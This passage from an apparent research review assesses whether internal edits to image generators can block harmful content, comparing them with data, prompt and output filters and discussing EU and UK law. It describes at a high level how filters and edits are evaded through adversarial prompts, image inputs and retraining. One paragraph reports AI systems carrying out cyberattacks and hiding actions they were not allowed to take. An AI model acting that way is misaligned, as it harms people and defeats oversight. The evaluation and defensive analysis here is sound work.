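- For steered text, scores on a broad list of behaviours at several strengths, with random directions as a control, following Ong and colleagues.
- The rate of needed refusals on both ordinary harmful requests and jailbreaks, following Goyal and Daumé.

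## Deciding whether an edit can serve as a content-safety control

An edit can pass every laboratory test and still fail as a safeguard if users can switch it off. On a hosted service, the operator runs the model and users only send requests, so an edit applied at runtime stays in place. When a developer releases the weights, users run their own copies and can leave the edit out.

### Hosted services and released weights

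Users of a hosted service can attack an edit only through the inputs that the service accepts. If it accepts only text, the edit has to withstand indirect descriptions, adversarial wording and repeated attempts. If the edit misses 2% of attempts, a user who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting the target at least once. Closing the account after five attempts keeps that chance below 10%, but the operator has to notice the attempts first. When an edit turns the target into something harmless, the operator has no record of the attempts unless it also logs when the gate opens.

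A service that accepts images needs a stronger edit, because edits that blocked most text prompts often failed against inputs derived from images. A service that lets customers fine-tune the model or add learned embeddings also needs one, since this gives them part of the access they would have with released weights.

When a model's weights are public, users can leave out a prompt or image filter as easily as a runtime edit. They can also try to undo a weight edit as many times as they like, because no operator limits them. A weight edit would be a real obstacle only if restoring the concept took about as much work as teaching it to a model that never had it, and if the edit were already in the first version the developer published. The original weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 are already public, so an edited copy restricts only the people who choose to use it.

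Such a copy can still be useful to someone with no reason to undo the edit, like a school that wants an image generator that doesn't produce nudity. If pupils use the generator only through the school's website, the school is in the same position as any other operator that hosts a model.

### Filtering data, prompts and images

Training data is filtered before the model exists, so users have no filter to switch off, and released models get the same protection as hosted ones. But the filter will miss some pictures in a very large collection, and a generator can combine things it learned from separate pictures. It can draw a horse on a sofa, for example, without having been trained on a picture of one. So removing every abusive image of a child from the training data doesn't guarantee that the model can't produce one. Blocking something new requires retraining, and Wu and colleagues give that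 expense as a reason for editing the model instead.

A prompt check runs before generation, so it saves the computing time of making an image that the service would have to block, but it can easily miss a request that describes the target indirectly. An output check examines the finished picture, so it applies equally whether the user named the target, described it or uploaded a photograph. Whether an edit suppresses the target can depend on which of these the user did.

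Xie and colleagues argue that users can get round output filters, and that such filters lack semantic control. A filter can reject a picture but can't remove one thing from it. Tan and colleagues add that filters on prompts and images block many harmless requests. They also cite MMA-Diffusion, an attack that uses optimised prompts to get past both kinds of filter. Adversarial prompts defeat many edits too, so the filters' vulnerability to them is a poor reason to prefer an edit.

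The complaint about harmless requests is more serious, because barred requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is for barred content, and a check catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of the others. In a million requests, it blocks 950 barred ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91% of the requests it blocks are harmless. A gate that opens by mistake does less harm, since it alters the picture without refusing the request. CASteer's gate opened so often on retained concepts that a filter with the same error rate would be unusable. However, users may not know that their picture was altered, whereas they would know if their request was refused.

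### What OpenAI reports using

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes filters at every stage but no edits to the model's activations or weights. OpenAI filters the training data to reduce personal information and explicit material. A language model checks each request against the company's policies. A second model, which can read both text and images, then checks all of the generator's inputs and the image it produces. OpenAI may also use unpublished methods, and other developers may work differently.

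The company tested the whole system with prompts it designed to produce images that break its rules. The table gives the results for the Sunburst version of the model, as percentages of the prompts in each category. The last column estimates how often the checks failed when there was something to stop. It equals the unsafe images shown divided by the total of blocked requests and unsafe images shown. If some of the blocked requests would have produced harmless images, the true failure rates are higher.

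| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Estimated failure rate of the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 | 4.7 |
| Sexual | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 | 0.6 |
| Hate | 87.7 | 11.9 | 0.36 | 2.9 |
| Violence and gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 | 3.8 |
| Self-harm | 76.6 | 22.3 | 1.13 | 4.8 |
| Extremism | 84.6 | 15.4 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 | 21.9 |

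The checks rarely failed on sexual content, the most common target in research on edits. They were much weaker on instructions for wrongdoing or scenes of it, perhaps because these are harder to recognise from a picture. An internal edit would be most useful in a category like this, where the other controls fail. But an edit also needs a target that looks or reads much the same each time, and wrongdoing varies even more than hate, which CASteer reduced far less than sexual content.

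Some of these figures come from few prompts. The percentages for extremism are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, and with no failures in 39 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7.4%. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with one failure in 193 prompts, in which case the true rate could still be as high as 2.4%. OpenAI notes that sample sizes vary and that no change from the previous version in unsafe images shown was statistically significant.

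Even a low failure rate can let through many unsafe images when a tool is widely used. OpenAI says in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), its November announcement of the next version, that people create 4 billion images a week with its tools. If one request in 10,000 resembled the test prompts, there would be 400,000 of them a week, and a failure rate of 1.09% would let through about 4,400 unsafe images. The new version has its own system card, according to OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.

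For sexual images of children, OpenAI also uses hash matching, which compares a short fingerprint of each image with fingerprints of known abuse images. Because this can't find new images, the company also runs a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, on everything users upload, and OpenAI's child safety team reports what it finds. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends both kinds of tool to other developers and points them to lists of known material, including AI-generated material. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its own classifier. These tools identify cases that people can report, whereas an edit that silently changes the picture would stop the image from being produced but could also hide the attempt to make it.

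### Reading activations instead of changing them

Access to a model's internals is also useful without editing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the Anthropic team that studies the inside of its models used to concentrate on a long-term attempt to understand networks fully by breaking them into components. The team now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, mainly monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that their output doesn't mention and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

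One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers who read only the text may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, does this much better than earlier Claude models. Another reason is that AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know what led to such decisions. This work concerns language models, so it is only indirect evidence about image safety, but it shows that one leading laboratory uses models' internals mostly to monitor and investigate.

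A mistaken reading also does less damage than a mistaken edit, because it leaves the output unchanged and a second check can correct the false alarm. An image service could measure how much of a steering direction is present during the early denoising steps, instead of subtracting it, and send suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate check. Cassano and colleagues' results support this approach, since the features they tested worked better for locating a target than for removing it.

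### Layers that fail together

Combining an edit with an output check should catch more than either does alone. Suppose a service receives 5,000 requests a day for barred content, all of which would succeed on the unedited model. An edit that misses 2% leaves 100. If an output check catches 95% of those, the number that reach users is

5,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 5.

This multiplication is valid only if the two controls fail independently. The 5% should be the check's miss rate on images that got past the edit, but operators usually know only its miss rate on barred images in general. At a 5% miss rate, the check would fail on 250 of the 5,000 requests. The number of images reaching users could therefore be anywhere from 0 a day, if none of the edit's 100 failures are among those 250, to 100 a day, if all of them are.

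The edit and the output check will probably miss some of the same images. A developer may have used the same detector to tune the edit and to check outputs. If they adjusted the edit until NudeNet found nothing, any remaining nudity is the kind that NudeNet misses, so the output check will miss it too. Unusual pictures can also get past both controls. A charcoal sketch might produce only a small dot product with a direction computed from photographs, and a classifier trained on photographs might not recognise it either. Attackers increase the overlap because they keep searching until they find a request that gets past the whole system.

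With a prompt check in place, the edit's overall miss rate can underestimate how many images get through. Suppose the check stops 4,000 of the 5,000 requests, mostly ones that name the target. The other 1,000 are mostly indirect, and the edit may handle them less well. If it misses 8% of these and would miss 0.5% of the 4,000 that the check stops, its overall miss rate is still 2%, but 80 images get through instead of the 20 that a 2% rate would give.

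An operator can measure the overlap by running the output check on images that got past the edit and having people judge what each one shows. This takes many requests because 5,000 yield only about 100 such images. Using different detectors to tune the edit and to check the output should reduce the overlap.

### Legal duties in the EU and the UK

Since 2 December 2026, EU law has prohibited AI-generated sexual content that shows people without their consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. INHOPE, an international network of hotlines for reporting abuse material, identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026).

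*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the AI Act's new bans. Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that create or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". It applies to anyone who places such a system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material. A company that breaks either rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

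These rules also affect general-purpose image generators. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers may not place an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material. Safe prompt design and abuse detection are given only as examples, so an internal edit could presumably count too. How much protection is adequate remains unsettled. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban, which are open for public comment until 8 January 2027, according to the Swedish news report *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (Techkoll, 2026).

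An edit is poorly suited to enforcing a rule about consent. The same picture can be legal or illegal depending on whether the person shown agreed to it, and the model's activations don't record that agreement. An operator relying on an edit would have to either remove more than the law forbids, such as all realistic nudity, or verify consent separately and turn the edit off for approved requests.

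The usual tests also don't cover "nudification", which starts from a photograph of a real, clothed person. Researchers mostly test edits by sending the I2P text prompts to a model, and a low count of exposed body parts on those prompts is weak evidence of whether someone can use the edited model to undress the person in a photograph. OpenAI deals with this risk by examining the uploaded picture and the prompt together.

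The ban also covers placing a system on the market, so developers who release weights may still be responsible when users run the model themselves. If a user can remove the safeguard by deleting a few lines of code, a regulator might reasonably doubt that it is adequate.

Edits meant to block child sexual abuse material are also hard to test directly. Researchers measure how completely an edit works by trying to generate the target content and counting the failures, but generating these images is a crime in many countries. A developer would usually have to test something broader and legal, such as whether the model can still produce sexual content involving adults. This is another reason to remove all sexual content from any generator that can draw children.

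In the UK, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on new offences of making or supplying nudification tools. These offences could apply to someone who undoes an edit and passes the model on, as well as to someone who builds a nudification app from scratch.

An edit does not fulfil some related duties. Jarovsky notes that since the same date, providers of older generative systems have had to mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. OpenAI does this with metadata and an invisible watermark. Data protection law can also require a company to delete a person's data. Xie and colleagues explain that concept erasure stops a model from expressing a concept, whereas machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular training examples. An edit that stops a generator from drawing someone's face would not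 by itself satisfy a request to erase the photographs it was trained on.

### Are internal edits worth adding?

A good argument for the simplest edits is that they add little or no computation per image, while an output check has to run another model on every picture. A good edit would also give more users a usable picture instead of wasting the generation. In OpenAI's test on sexual content, about 10% of the prompts led to a safe picture and nearly all the rest led to no picture. But the operator will still need the output check until an edit is almost perfect, and using both saves little.

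Supporters also point out that runtime edits are easy to switch on and off and to extend to new targets. Filters are now about as flexible. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes open models that classify messages according to a policy the developer writes in plain language. Developers can change the rule by editing the text, without retraining the model. These models check prompts and written replies, not images, but the image monitor in OpenAI's own service also reasons from written policies.

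Adding targets to an edit can have hidden effects even when it requires no training. Tan and colleagues expect services to receive new requests from celebrities and copyright holders, and their method handles these by adding phrases to a list. In the version that uses CLIP, the score for barred content is

L⁺ = log( (1/M) Σ exp(x · yₘ / τ) ),

where x is the vector for the unfinished image, yₘ is the vector for a barred phrase, M is the number of barred phrases and τ is a constant. A second score, L⁻, does the same for harmless phrases, and the method intervenes when L⁺ is larger. The exponential makes the best match dominate, so one strong match should be enough. However, dividing by M lowers the score as the list grows. Suppose x · yₘ / τ is 25 for one phrase and 15 for every other, and L⁻ is 21. With two barred phrases, L⁺ is 24.3 and the method intervenes. With 100, L⁺ is 20.4 and it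 doesn't, although the picture is the same. An operator would need to retest the old targets whenever the list grew.

The third argument is that an edit can remove one thing from a picture and leave the rest alone. The best results do this, but edits often also change look-alikes, layouts and pictures of people. An output check never alters the pictures it approves. For a service with mostly innocent users, small changes to every image could be worse than a few wrongful refusals. A strict gate on when the edit applies would reduce these changes but would also miss more of the target.

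Another possible objection is that most of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Edits have left more unsafe images on newer generators, such as 11.5% with SafeDIG on FLUX. That rate is clearly too high for an edit to be the only safeguard, though it is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 1.09% because the prompts and definitions of "unsafe" differ. A useful experiment would test the same requests on a current model with an edit alone, an output check alone and both together. If the combination let through far fewer unsafe images than the check alone and ordinary pictures stayed the same, the edit would be worth having on a hosted service even if it failed fairly often by itself.

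### What to demand for each kind of content

For every row below, a developer should test the edit on the exact model and settings that it will release or run.

| Kind of content | Before relying on an edit in a hosted service | Before relying on an edit in released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | Tests that start from photographs of clothed people (with consent); an output check measured on the edit's own failures; a separate way to verify consent if the service allows any nudity | Realistic nudity stays absent after retraining and with image inputs; no unedited version is public |
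| Child sexual abuse material | Hash matching, classifiers and reporting already in place; the edit removes all sexual content and serves only as an extra layer | Filtered training data; brief retraining doesn't restore sexual content of any kind |
| Adult nudity | Few failures on indirect and adversarial prompts, with people checking a sample; swimwear, medical images and clothed people look the same as before | The same results when users add learned embeddings or steer the activations |
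| Violence and hate | Separate results for each category; news and historical scenes still work | Separate retraining tests for each category, since one may return when another doesn't |
| Characters and artists' styles | Tests with descriptions that avoid the name; similar characters and artists remain recognisable | A few reference pictures don't bring the character or style back |
| Dangerous knowledge in text | Open questions and jailbreaks as well as multiple choice; the model still refuses what it should | Retraining on some of the removed facts doesn't bring back the others |
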